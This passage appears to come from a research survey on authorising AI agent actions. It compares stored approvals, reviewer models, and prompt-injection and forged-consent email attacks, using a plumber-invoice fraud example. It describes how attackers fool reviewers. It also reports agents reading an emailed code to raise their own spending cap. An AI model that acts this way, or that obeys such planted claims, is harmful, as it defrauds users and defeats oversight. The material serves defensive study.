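$$\Pr\big[M(G_h, a) = \text{allow} \;\big|\; M(G_0, a) \neq \text{allow}\big],$$

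where $M$ is the harness's decision and $G_0$ is a fresh start with no stored approvals. This is the share of actions that would once have needed a yes but now run silently.

| Agent | What one yes covers later | Share that runs silently after 64 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | Any use of the same tool | 100% |
| Gemini CLI | Any command that runs the same program | 84% |
| Codex | Any command that begins with the same words | 12% |
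| OpenCode | The exact command, in the same project | 11% |

Goose reached 100% after a single task. If a payment assistant stored approvals that broadly, approving the plumber's invoice once would permit payments of any amount to anyone.

To measure the effect on attacks, Zhang and colleagues ran 508 AgentDojo cases with six models, using approvals that covered a whole tool. After 64 harmless tasks, the attack success rate had risen from zero to 35.1% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and to 27.9% with GPT-4.1. It stayed at zero with Claude Sonnet 5 because the model almost never attempted the harmful action. The rates rose because the harness had stopped requesting approval for harmful actions, not because the models had generally become easier to fool. Gemini's rate of attempts even fell from 90% to 48%.

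The starting rate is zero because an attack counts as successful in the experiment only if it needs no new approval. In practice, a user who accepts nearly every prompt would approve some of these attacks anyway. Stored approvals therefore probably add less risk than the figures suggest, although they remove any chance the user had of noticing an attack.

Attacks succeeded much less often when the stored approvals were narrower. For the four models that the attacks affected most, attack success rates were between 11.4% and 35.1% when an approval covered the whole tool, and between 1.2% and 3.9% when it covered only the exact resource. Some attacks still succeeded because an identical action can have a different meaning in a later task. The second payment is an example, since it exactly matches a stored approval to "send £240 to the account ending 7731".

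The same command can also have a different effect if something around it changes. For example, a user may approve a command that runs a project's tests, and an attacker may later replace the program it starts. Zhang and colleagues tried 55 cases of this general kind on the real Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose. Stored approvals raised the attack success rate by 24.9 percentage points on average, with the smallest increases on Codex.

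Zhang and colleagues propose storing the circumstances along with the approval. Before reusing an approval, the harness would check whether the facts that gave the action its meaning still hold. If one had changed, it would ask again and show the user what was different. They haven't built this, and they leave open which facts a harness needs to keep. A stricter existing system, PAuth, ties each approval to one task. It cut the attack success rate to zero, but users have to approve the same action again in every new task, which brings back the prompts they had stopped reading.

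For the plumber, a harness could record the payee's account, the largest permitted amount, the invoice number and whether the user has already paid it. Approval of a single invoice should end once the payment is made, like the certificates in Zhu and Wang's design. A standing consent to pay the plumber could reasonably last for months while the saved account stays the same, so an instruction several weeks old can authorise the 3 a.m. payment. An expiry date is still useful because the harness can't detect every relevant change. For example, the user may have fallen out with the plumber and forgotten about the scheduled job.

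Claude Code treats approvals that users type into the conversation more narrowly. According to Anthropic's documentation, such an approval normally covers one action and must name whatever makes that action dangerous. If the reviewer has blocked a force-push, which overwrites a shared history of code changes, "you can force-push" isn't enough; the user has to name the branch. But when Anthropic examined dangerous actions that the reviewer had allowed, it found that the reviewer had sometimes treated approval of an earlier, similar action as consent to the new one.

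### Does the answer control the action?

A user can read a request, clearly approve or reject it, and still not get that result. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) test for two such failures: rejected work that runs anyway and approved work that never finishes.

Researchers replayed 59 public workflows for n8n, a tool that links AI models to other services. Each workflow had an approval step, and the researchers intercepted outgoing requests so that the tests had no real effects. In four workflows, the action ran even after the user chose "Reject". Three of these never checked the user's answer before sending a customer a reply, queuing a video or publishing a post. The fourth followed its rejection branch, but that branch wrote "Approved" in the status field.

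In 300 test conversations across three models, no model carried out an action the user had denied. The models left 7 of 300 approved tasks unfinished, sometimes because they asked again for permission they already had.

The software around the models lost much more approved work:

- **Resuming after a pause.** CrewAI, a framework for building agents, recorded approvals but failed to reschedule some of the approved steps. In the tests, 336 of 672 approved actions never happened. A repair to its record of pending work brought this to zero.
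- **Approving two things at once.** When a user approved two cancellations in one combined reply, Google's Agent Development Kit carried out only one. This happened in all three tasks with each model, but never when the replies came separately.
- **Changed conditions.** In tests with the framework Agno, a user approved a transfer on condition that a reserve stayed in the account. Another payment then used up the money. The transfer still ran in all four approved cases.
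- **Changed minds.** Also with Agno, a user withdrew one transfer and approved another. In four cases, the withdrawn transfer ran before the software had processed the new message.

Deng and colleagues chose cases where they expected trouble, so these numbers don't measure how common such failures are. But they do show that a log entry with the user's answer isn't evidence that the answer took effect. If the user replies "no, don't pay that account, use the one on the printed quote", the harness has to cancel the pending payment before it does anything else. It should also recheck any condition attached to an approval when it makes the payment.

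#### Tying a yes to one exact action

Sometimes the agent can supply the approval itself. In *I-HITL*, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a digital wallet with a daily spending cap, access to the user's email and some invoices to pay. The cap was too low to cover all the invoices, and raising it required a code that the wallet company emailed to the user. With no attacker involved, all the models except Claude Opus 5.5 read the code from the inbox and raised the cap in at least one of 20 runs.

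I-HITL stands for "inalienable human-in-the-loop". Its central requirement is approval-binding, which means that a proof of approval is valid only for a message that the person saw and approved. If $m$ is the message, $\pi$ the proof and $vk$ the key for checking it, then

$$\text{Verify}(vk, m, \pi) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{Approved}(m) = 1.$$

Breckenridge and colleagues prove that no protocol can guarantee this if everything between the person and the service passes through a computer that the agent controls, because the agent could imitate whatever the person would send. They therefore built Countersign, a prototype that uses the person's phone as a separate, trusted device. For the invoice, it would work like this:

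1. The phone shows the exact payment, £240 to the account ending 7731.
2. The user approves it with a fingerprint or face scan.
3. A key in the phone's secure hardware signs that message.
4. The bank checks the signature against the payment it is about to make. If the agent has changed a single digit, the check fails.

Breckenridge and colleagues don't model whether the user reads the screen before approving, or whether the same proof is used more than once. Without a unique number in each message, the signature for the requested payment would also be valid for the second payment, since the amount and the account are the same.

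## How much of the context should a reviewer see?

Requiring a phone to sign every payment would bring back the approval prompts that people stop reading. Several companies have therefore handed most approvals to an automatic reviewer, and its designers have to choose what it reads. Siu and colleagues' description of the context suggests giving it everything, including the full history and every tool result. But the reviewer is also a language model, so text that misleads the agent can mislead the reviewer. A reviewer that reads the plumber's email could check the account number, but the email could also mislead it into believing that a second £240 is due.

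### Three reviewers and their inputs

Claude Code's auto mode came out in March 2026. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, gained a similar reviewer called Auto-review in April. Google had described a third design, the User Alignment Critic for Chrome's agent, in December 2025. They work from different inputs, shown here for auto mode as it was at launch:

| | Auto mode | Auto-review | User Alignment Critic |
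|---|---|---|---|
| What the user wants | All the user's messages | The user's messages | The user's stated goal |
| The agent's visible messages | No | Yes | No |
| The agent's hidden reasoning | No | No | No |
| Earlier tool calls | Yes | Relevant ones | No |
| Tool results | No | Relevant ones | No |
| The proposed action | In full | In full | Metadata only |
| Which actions it reviews | All except reading, edits inside the project and actions that a rule already allows | Those that would otherwise wait for a person, mainly requests to leave the sandbox | Every action |

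Anthropic withholds the agent's messages from the reviewer because the agent could use them to argue for a bad action, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved it. It also withholds tool results because hostile text arrives through them. In its example, a file contains an instruction to post a project's secret keys to an outside address "for validation". The reviewer never reads the file, but it can still block the call because the user never asked the agent to send keys there. A separate scanner reads the tool results and adds a warning for the agent if one looks like an injection.

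OpenAI's reasons concern the division of labour more than the inputs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, point out that developers train the main agent to finish tasks, which puts it under pressure to treat an approval as one more obstacle. A separate reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run. They want it to weigh the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the action's likely effect, and much of what an agent learns about its environment comes from tool results. According to *Auto-review*, the reviewer can also run read-only checks when information is missing, though it rarely does.

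Google went furthest in the other direction. Chrome's planning model reads web pages, so planted text can steer it. The critic receives no unfiltered web content, so Parker argues that a page can't poison it directly. He accepts that the critic has less context but considers its job simpler, since it only approves or rejects an action. A page can still influence the critic indirectly by misleading the planner, because the critic reads metadata about the planner's action. Parker doesn't specify what the metadata includes and gives no error rates, so the critic's accuracy can't be compared with that of the other two.

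### What happened when Anthropic changed the inputs

Only Anthropic has reported an experiment on the choice of inputs. Anthropic tried other combinations on a set of real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised:

- **User messages, tool calls, agent messages and tool results.** The reviewer did worse than with the first two alone. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent less room to present its action favourably.
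- **Tool calls only.** The reviewer missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for, because it had no record of the request.
- **User messages and tool calls.** This was the compromise that Anthropic released.

So extra context can hurt a reviewer's decisions even when nobody is attacking, though the evidence is thin. Anthropic gives no figures for the alternatives, and the set contains only 52 actions, so a few cases could account for the difference. Anthropic also reports only the combined effect of agent messages and tool results. If the messages did all the damage, a reviewer that read only the tool results might do better than the released one. And because the test used overreaching actions, it doesn't measure how much ignoring tool results protects the reviewer from planted text, so that part of the case rests on argument.

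### A job number from nowhere

This protection also keeps the reviewer from knowing where the agent got its information. Suppose the agent proposes to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID. As Anthropic acknowledges, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the ID in a search or made it up.

Auto mode instructs its reviewer to treat whatever the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one incident Anthropic logged, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent listed the jobs on a shared cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode should block this, since the job might have belonged to somebody else.

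The invoice would cause the same problem. A reviewer with auto mode's inputs would see the instruction "Pay the plumber's invoice that came by email" and a call to send £240 to the account ending 7731. Neither the amount nor the account number appears in the instruction. The reviewer couldn't tell whether the agent took them from a genuine invoice, took them from an altered one or made them up, so a strict reviewer would block the call every time.

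A reviewer with Auto-review's inputs could find both figures in the email, which would rule out an invented or miscopied account number. It still couldn't distinguish the requested payment from the payment to the altered account, because the altered email contains the fraudster's number. Reading tool results therefore helps the reviewer catch the agent's own mistakes, but not this fraud. Reading them would also expose the reviewer to the request for another £240 further down the email.

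Auto mode's inputs are better suited to catching the second payment. They would include one request from the user, one completed payment call and a proposal for an identical call, but no text from the email that could make the second payment seem justified. Chrome's critic might not detect the repetition if its metadata covers only the current action.

Sometimes the agent can supply the missing fact by putting it into the call. For example, a deletion command may name its target through a variable whose value the agent may have set somewhere the reviewer can't see. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that the reviewer blocks such a command, and that the agent can propose it again with the full path written out, which shows the reviewer the target. This wouldn't help with the invoice, because the account number is already in the call and the reviewer still has no reliable record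 of where it came from.

### How often are the reviewers wrong?

Auto mode reviews an action in up to two steps. A fast filter answers yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the same model looks at the same record again and reasons before it decides. Anthropic measured the filter alone and then the two steps together:

| Test set | Measure | Filter only | Both steps |
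|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Dangerous actions let through | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions let through | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% is the most informative of these numbers because it comes from things an agent really tried to do. But it represents only about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The set also contains only actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed.

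In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but treated some sign of consent as consent to the specific action. For example, a user had said "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change), and the reviewer took that to cover a force-push. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but found no version that did more good than harm. More context wouldn't obviously help, since the reviewer already had the user's words. The reviewer has to work out how far a short request extends, which is the same difficulty Zhu and Wang had with their certificates.

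#### Auto-review's figures

OpenAI's reviewer examines far fewer actions, because most stay in the sandbox. In what Trębacz and colleagues call an illustrative snapshot of use inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox, and the reviewer examined the other 720, each of which would otherwise have interrupted someone. The reviewer denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

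For safety, Trębacz and colleagues report recall, the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer stops. It is 100% minus the false-negative rate.

- On synthetic cases of overreach, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations, recall was 90.3%.
- On synthetic prompt injections, it was 99.3%. This covers attacks that run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. When they included destructive deletions and tampering with data, recall fell to 90.2%. They explain that the reviewer mostly allowed these extra cases because they weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed.
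- On the hard version of a benchmark called MonitoringBench, it was 96.1%. A run counts as caught if the reviewer rejects any action in it, which is easier than rejecting the one that does the harm.

OpenAI's reviewer missed 9.7% of overreach cases and auto mode missed 17%, but these rates aren't directly comparable because the two companies used different cases, and OpenAI's were synthetic. The reviewer also can't stop actions it never examines. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model with hidden aims could do damage inside the sandbox or make a harmful request look innocent. Their human and automated testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

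#### How many blocks are correct?

These rates don't show how likely it is that a blocked action was really dangerous. That also depends on how common dangerous actions are, and the published figures don't include this. Let $r$ be the share of proposed actions that are dangerous, $m$ the false-negative rate and $f$ the false-positive rate. Then

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{blocked}) = \frac{r(1-m)}{r(1-m) + (1-r)f}.$$

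Assume, purely for illustration, that one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Among 10,000 actions there are then 10 dangerous ones. At auto mode's rates, the reviewer blocks 8.3 of them on average and misses 1.7. It also blocks 0.4% of the 9,990 harmless actions, which is about 40. Only 17% of its blocks are correct. Other assumptions give very different results:

| Assumed share of dangerous actions | Dangerous actions blocked, per 10,000 | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
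|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 40 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 | 17% |
| 1 in 100 | 83 | 17 | 40 | 68% |

A user who finds that most blocks are mistaken will be tempted to override them all. OpenAI limits the harm from this by making each override apply to one exact action and one retry. The reviewer then examines the action again, with the user's approval in the record, and can still refuse it.

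The same assumption helps explain why Anthropic added the second step. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the filter alone would block about 850 harmless actions in every 10,000 actions. The second step prevents about 810 of these mistaken blocks but lets through roughly one more dangerous action. It is therefore worthwhile only if a missed dangerous action does less harm than about 780 mistaken blocks. In coding, the agent usually has to retry once after a mistaken block. If a mistaken block of a payment cost the user 50p in delay, the break-even loss would be about £390, which is more than the plumber's £240 but much less than £24,000. A payment assistant could reasonably use both steps for small sums and the stricter filter alone for large ones, though it would need error rates from payments instead of code.

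### Giving the reviewer facts instead of text

Between March and August 2026, Anthropic gave its reviewer more context without giving it the tool results. The change followed a two-week pilot in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer mainly by adding facts about its surroundings:

- **Repository visibility and destination.** When the agent wants to push code, the reviewer gets information about whether the destination is public, private or trusted. The same push can be routine if it goes to the team's private repository and a leak if it goes to a public one.
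- **Git state.** Git is the software that tracks versions of the code. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, the reviewer learns whether there is any to lose.

Anthropic also wrote explicit rules on where secrets and confidential data may go. Apollo then tested the new reviewer on attacks that Anthropic never had access to. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across these attacks and those Apollo had shared, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed the attacks to find the reviewer's weak points, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use. The improvement on unseen attacks is still good evidence that the extra context helped, although the new rules may have contributed.

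Unlike a tool result, this context comes from the harness. For the git check, the harness runs the command itself and reports only whether there is staged, modified or untracked work. Because the answer is just yes or no, an attacker can't use it to pass an argument to the reviewer. Costa and colleagues use the same idea in FIDES, which restricts the quarantined model to a fixed list of answers.

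A fact can affect the reviewer's decision only if the reviewer can read it. Anthropic explains that the reviewer assumes a repository is private unless its host and name, or something in the conversation, indicate otherwise. The user can change that assumption by writing that the repository is public, but the agent can't change it by running a command to look up the repository's visibility, because the reviewer sees the command and not its output.

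Developers can now use a small program in Claude Code to attach a note to a tool's result, and Anthropic has the reviewer read the note as information from the application. A payment assistant could do the same for the invoice. Ordinary code would compare the account number with the saved payees and attach "matches the saved payee Plumber" or "came from an email, matches no saved payee". The reviewer could then distinguish the requested payment from the payment to the altered account without reading anything the fraudster wrote.

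By November 2026 the reviewer also read CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent, and no longer saw read-only calls such as file searches. This applies to reviews that Claude Code requests itself; in many sessions, Anthropic's servers now do the checking instead. Reading CLAUDE.md lets a rule like "never force push" guide both the agent and the reviewer. But the file often sits in the project, where other people may be able to edit it. Anthropic doesn't let the reviewer take its own settings from project files, because a downloaded repository could then add its own permissions.

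User messages can also disappear from the record. If the user writes "don't push", the reviewer blocks pushes. But it rereads that message from the conversation at every check, so the limit is lost if compaction removes the message. This may have happened to Summer Yue's instruction to her email agent. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule in the settings for any limit that must always apply.

#### The planted commands and real sessions

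In the study with paid testers, the testers stopped 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands, while the reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053. Anthropic reports that the testers stopped only six of the 116 commands the reviewer allowed, so requiring these inattentive testers to approve each command as a second check would have raised the total only from 937 to 943.

Anthropic found a gap in the same direction in real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Because all the sessions had been flagged, neither percentage applies to sessions in general.

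### The July 2026 injection test

Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test whether planted instructions could get past the reviewers. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, which Anthropic didn't see beforehand, and ran each one ten times per model. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data. Anthropic published these attack success rates:

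| Agent and model | Without a reviewer | With a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0 of 720 attempts for each model |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The zero success rates provide almost no evidence of how well auto mode's reviewer works, because the Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. The 720 attempts are also weaker evidence than 720 different attacks would be, because they consist of 72 scenarios run ten times each. If only the scenarios count as independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%.

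In the Codex row, auto-review cut successful attacks by about 70%, well short of the 99.3% recall that Trębacz and colleagues measured on their own injections. Trajectory Labs' attacks may have been harder to recognise, or some may have succeeded through actions that never reached the reviewer.

The underlying models differ far too much for the gap between 0% and 5.83% to show the effect of reading tool results, which Auto-review does and auto mode doesn't. GPT-5.6 Sol also ran at its maximum reasoning effort, while the Claude models ran at a high setting. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, so all the tested models were facing them for the first time. Both agents used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, which lacked the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own browser extensions. Codex did worse on tasks that used the browser, so those safeguards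 might have changed its result. Anthropic adds that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out.

### Results since then

Willison accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but pointed out that it still missed 11% of the planted commands and wanted more independent tests. He was particularly worried about software packages whose setup instructions look ordinary but include a step that steals data. A reviewer that reads only the command may have no reason to object.

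Within weeks, the security researcher Johann Rehberger independently found an attack that he says gets past auto mode with Opus 5 in 80% of tries (Willison, 2026). Willison first called it a prompt injection, then corrected himself on 30 August, because the agent never obeyed a planted instruction. Instead, something in its environment made an ordinary-looking step harmful. Trajectory Labs didn't test this kind of attack, so the result doesn't contradict the zeros, but it does show how little they cover.

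In a few of Rehberger's runs, the agent noticed that hostile code was running and tried to stop it, but the reviewer blocked the clean-up command. The agent's evidence would have been in its tool results and its own messages, and auto mode's reviewer reads neither. Without that evidence, an urgent repair can look like an unexplained attempt to kill a process.

Rehberger and Willison conclude that an agent exposed to attackers should run in a sandbox with restricted network access, whatever reviewer it has. For agents that run continuously, OpenAI similarly combines Auto-review with a sandbox, monitoring and a separate identity for each agent. Its consumer product of this kind, dots, also has a separate check before the agents act, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production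 systems themselves.

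## Can an attacker forge the context?

An agent, a harness and a reviewer all decide from a description of the situation, and outsiders write part of that description, such as the fraudster's account number in the altered invoice. An email can also include a false claim that the user has already agreed to something, which makes an unauthorised action look authorised. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, who extended contextual integrity to agents' actions, tested how agents handle such claims. They argue that no agent can reject all the false ones without also rejecting some true ones.

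### Emails that differ in one clause

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 4,200 scenarios in pairs. In one scenario of each pair, the user asks an assistant only to summarise or check some emails, and one email falsely claims that someone has already authorised the assistant to reply. In the other, the user has asked the assistant to send such replies, and a neutral clause replaces the false claim. The two emails otherwise match closely in length, tone and topic, and both mention an assistant. The rules for generating the scenarios also banned the usual signs of prompt injection, such as text telling a model to ignore its instructions.

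Two injection detectors had AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59 on these emails. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless email. A perfect detector gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5, so the detector at 0.43 tended to score the harmless emails slightly higher. That may be because the harmless emails often invite the assistant to reply, which looks more like an instruction than a statement that permission exists. The user's request also differs between the attack and harmless cases, but a detector that scores only the email can't use that difference.

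Training against injection did not help either. A model trained with SecAlign sent unauthorised replies to 88.2% of the emails claiming authority, compared with 54.0% for its base model. A claim of authority isn't an instruction, so the training's failure to help is unsurprising, but it is harder to explain why the model got worse. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian conclude that current safety training may make agents less secure and less useful, though one trained model is weak evidence for that.

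*SecPO* (October 2026), a training method, still assumes that explicit labels distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted data for the agent. Such a label would correctly mark the email as data, but the agent would still have to decide whether to believe the email's claims.

### An attacker that revises its emails

In a further test, the attacker was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote emails to an assistant running on the same model. After each failure, a judge model explained to the attacker why the assistant had declined, and the attacker tried again. For each of 150 scenarios, the attacker had three separate series of up to 15 emails. The user's request never authorised sending anything, so any call to the assistant's email-sending tool counted as a successful attack.

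The attacker succeeded in 145 scenarios, and its first email was enough in 61.4% of cases. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then sent the best emails, unchanged, to assistants running on three other models:

| Assistant's model | Success of the original emails | Success of the revised emails |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.67% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.0% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.7% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 49.7% | 92.6% |

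The most common false claim was that the user had delegated such replies in an earlier message, which the sender appeared to be quoting. In one example, the assistant recognised the original permission as an injection because it came from the sender. When the same permission appeared in a forged quotation from the user, the assistant took it for the user's own instruction.

The test made the assistant's job harder than necessary by telling it to act directly when sending seemed appropriate, and not to ask the user or prepare a draft. The unauthorised emails were also mostly routine business replies. In one run, an intermediate version of the attack failed because the assistant thought a formal compliance record needed the user's personal sign-off, so it might also be more likely to resist a request for money.

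Ordinary software could also have stopped many of these attacks. A Conseca policy or a CaMeL plan for "summarise my emails" doesn't need to include sending one, whatever the emails contain. A harness could search the user's sent mail for the quoted message, since an outsider normally can't add anything there. The 96.7% figure therefore measures how easily the model accepts a forged quotation, not how often a well-designed system would act on it. The problem is harder when the user says "reply to anything that needs a quick yes", because the sending tool then has to be available and the emails determine what to send.

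Some attacks need no false claim of consent. In another experiment, the attacker was supposed to use only arguments, such as that delay would harm the user or that a reply was a formality. It succeeded against GPT-5.2 in 79.0% of cases, although GPT-5.2 had instructions to check with the user when unsure. The same approach rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat the 79.0% as illustrative because the attacker sometimes broke its rules and invented consent. Still, an instruction to check when unsure is of little use if the attacker's email removes the assistant's doubts.

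### The impossibility argument

A more careful model would probably do better on all these tests, but the impossibility argument concerns cases in which careful reading can't help. Suppose the plumber's email gives a new account, ending 7731, and says the plumber has changed banks. This may be true, or a fraudster may have written it. If the email and everything else the agent can see are the same in both cases, the agent has no basis for deciding differently between them.

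An appendix to the November 2026 version of the paper states this formally. Let $w^+$ be the situation in which an action $a$ is appropriate, and $w^-$ the one in which an attacker has forged the appearance of $w^+$. For a given set of checks $V$, the agent observes

$$O_V(w) = (z_V(w),\, u_V(w)),$$

where $z_V$ is the evidence it has verified and $u_V$ is everything else, including the conversation, its memory and the results of its tools. Its policy $\pi_V$ gives the probability of carrying out $a$ after each possible observation. If $O_V(w^+) = O_V(w^-)$, that probability is the same number $p$ in both situations. Hence

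$$\underbrace{\pi_V(O_V(w^-), a)}_{\text{attack let through: } p} \;+\; \underbrace{1-\pi_V(O_V(w^+), a)}_{\text{genuine case blocked: } 1-p} \;=\; 1.$$

At least one of the two error rates must be 50% or more. If the agent always makes the same decision on the same evidence, one of them is 100%.

Take 100 invoices with new bank details, 95 genuine and 5 forged, which the agent can't tell apart:

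| Chance of paying, $p$ | Genuine invoices blocked, on average | Forged invoices paid, on average | Sum of the error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 of 95 | 5 of 5 | 0% + 100% |
| 90% | 9.5 of 95 | 4.5 of 5 | 10% + 90% |
| 50% | 47.5 of 95 | 2.5 of 5 | 50% + 50% |
| 0% | 95 of 95 | 0 of 5 | 100% + 0% |

The error rates always add up to 100%, but the number of mistakes varies. Paying everything causes 5 mistakes and blocking everything causes 95. Which is better depends on what the mistakes cost. If a forged payment loses $K$ and a blocked genuine one costs $B$, the expected cost is

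$$95(1-p)B + 5pK.$$

This changes at a constant rate as $p$ rises, so one of the extremes is always at least as good as anything in between. Paying everything is cheaper if $B$, the cost of a blocked payment in trouble and delay, is more than $K/19$, which is £12.63 for invoices of £240 and £1,263 for invoices of £24,000.

Randomising has a further drawback when the forger can try again. If the agent has a 10% chance of paying each invoice and decides afresh each time, a forger who sends ten invoices has a 65% chance of at least one payment. If the agent instead pays every invoice, fraudsters who learn of it will send more forgeries, and the 5% will rise over time.

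*Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) found a similar tradeoff when it tested whether models could translate or edit text containing an injection without obeying the injection or dropping it. None of the 48 combinations of models and defenses reliably avoided both failures. The model that preserved text best scored 96.5% on preservation but only 47.8% on security, while the most secure defenses scored 99.3% on security and 71.0% to 73.9% on preservation. The best choice depended on how much worse it was for an agent to be hijacked than to drop a passage.

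### How far the theorem reaches

The proof is short because its conclusion follows almost directly from its main assumption, that there is a genuine situation and a forged one that look identical to the agent. It doesn't show that every deployment has such a pair. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge this in the appendix, explaining that a trusted verifier could remove the ambiguity. In the abstract, they go further and claim that an adversary can always make a blocked action look legitimate. The theorem supports that claim only if some pair remains indistinguishable under every available set of checks, which has to be established for each system.

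The theorem also takes the right answer as given. Two colleagues might still disagree about whether an assistant may forward a medical note, even with better evidence about who requested it.

Siu and colleagues are more optimistic, and present security checks on the full context as a way to resolve the trade-off between security and usefulness. The two positions are compatible, because one of Siu and colleagues' oracles always identifies the true source of an input. That oracle would distinguish the plumber's email from the fraudster's. A real harness only approximates it, and the trade-off returns wherever the harness gets the source wrong.

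Two other impossibility results concern how defenses and models work, not what information they have. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) shows that software that rewrites prompts before a model reads them can't simultaneously treat similar prompts similarly, leave safe prompts unchanged and make every output safe. The result doesn't cover systems that may reject a prompt. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues that today's models can't guarantee, by internal means alone, that planted text never controls their behaviour. Even a new kind of model to which neither result applied couldn't distinguish the plumber from a fraudster who sent the same text.

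*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) draws on 37 public incidents for its tests of agents, including a 2024 payment case at Arup in Hong Kong that involved a deepfake video conference.

#### Newer models with and without the records

The DeputyBench agents work in simulated companies, where they can look up payees, approvals and policies. Each forbidden request has a permitted twin with the same business goal. In some forbidden cases, all the evidence comes from the person making the request, or that person insists on an approval that doesn't exist. In the twin, the company's own records confirm the claim. These are the results for three of the strongest models and the weakest of the twelve tested:

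| Model | Forbidden requests without a forbidden action | Permitted requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Astra | 99.1% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 4 | 98.2% | 94.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.3% | 92.7% |
| Seed 2.1 Turbo | 62.7% | 90.6% |

The high scores show that strong models can often find the deciding fact when a trustworthy record contains it. But the people making these requests follow fixed scripts, unlike the attacker that revised its emails, so we can't tell from the scores whether the newer models would resist an attacker who adapts.

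Zhao and Lin also ran a controlled study of six models on 27 tasks. They removed the records that showed whether the action was permitted, so the permitted and forbidden versions of each task looked the same. The models included Gemini 4 and Seed 2.1 Turbo, but not GPT 6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

| Deciding records | Permitted version: task completed or action taken | Forbidden version: forbidden action taken |
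|---|---|---|
| Available | 89.1% | 3.5% |
| Hidden | 9.9% | 10.7% |

When the records were hidden, agents acted at nearly the same rate in both versions, as the theorem predicts. They withheld 90.1% of the permitted actions and took 10.7% of the forbidden ones. These error rates add up to 100.8%, and the excess over 100% is due to chance. When agents could look up the right fact in the records, the sum fell to 14.4%, which includes permitted tasks they failed to finish for other reasons.

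### Checks that separate the two cases

An agent can avoid the trade-off for an invoice if it finds a fact that distinguishes the genuine situation from the forged one. Each available check provides such facts for some invoices and has its own drawback.

#### Authenticated senders

Authenticating the sender's address stops a stranger from posing as the plumber, and it is easy for the user if the plumber's mail provider supports it. But if the user has only just hired the plumber, somebody still has to confirm that the address belongs to the right business. An email sent from a hacked mailbox would also pass the check.

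Authentication also applies only to the message as a whole, not to quotations inside it. In the successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the forged permission typically appeared as a quotation from the user in somebody else's email. A harness should treat such a quotation as the sender's words until it finds the original in the user's own records.

A genuine sender may also have no right to settle the question. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) examined twelve defenses for agents that choose between options using outside evidence. The attack it studied got past checks on whether the evidence came from a trusted source, whether it changed the decision, and whether the action served the user. Checking whether the speaker was entitled to make that claim about that subject exposed the attack. The plumber, for example, is entitled to name the account but not to say that the user has agreed to a second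 payment. This check requires somebody to specify who may speak about what.

#### A trusted payee record

Suppose that 80 of the 95 genuine invoices use a saved account this time, and all 5 forged ones use a new account. The harness can pay those 80 at once. It still can't distinguish between the other 20, and a quarter of them are forged, up from one in twenty. If each forged invoice paid loses £240, paying all 20 would make sense only if blocking a genuine one cost more than £80. The record therefore removes most of the delays but leaves 20 invoices that need a further check.

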